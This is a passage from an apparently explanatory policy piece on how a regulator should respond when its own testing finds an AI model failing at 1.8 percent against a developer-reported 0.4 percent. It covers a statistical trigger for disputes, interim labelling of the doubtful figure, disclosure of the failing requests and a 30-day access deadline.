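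| In-use testing | Partial, shows a gap but not its cause | Strong | Strong, if the requests look ordinary | Partial, shows a gap but not its cause |
| Penalties and whistleblower protection | Weak | Weak if the rules allow the method | Weak | Strong if detection is likely |

The 0.4 percent figure would have passed an inspection of the developer's records, because the records were accurate. It would also have passed in-use testing limited to the chat product.

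### What to do while the figure is in doubt

The checks might take two or three weeks. In the meantime, the regulator should use the worse figure to decide how closely to look, which in this case means starting closer scrutiny because of the 1.8 percent. It should wait until it knows the cause before deciding on a penalty. It should also mark the 0.4 percent as disputed on its website, much as the NRC uses a grey "D" for doubtful reactor data.

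The regulator needs a fixed trigger so that it doesn't treat every unlucky result as a dispute. For a reported failure rate of 0.4 percent, the trigger could be seven or more failures in 500. An honest developer would fail that often in about one of every 225 tests, while a developer with a true rate of 1.8 percent would do so in about 79 percent of tests. A regulator that tested six honest developers every week would get one or two false alarms a year. That is acceptable if a false alarm leads to a few weeks of extra checks, but too many if it stops a launch.

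The regulator should tell the developer about the nine requests as soon as it has secured a copy of the model, because other people could be exploiting the same weaknesses. Fixing those nine isn't enough to end the dispute, since the model may fail just as often on requests nobody has tried. The regulator should test the repaired model with new requests.

The developer should also have a deadline, perhaps 30 days, to provide the model and records. If it misses the deadline, the regulator should publish its own figure of 1.8 percent, with its interval, in place of the disputed 0.4 percent until the developer gives it the access to check further.
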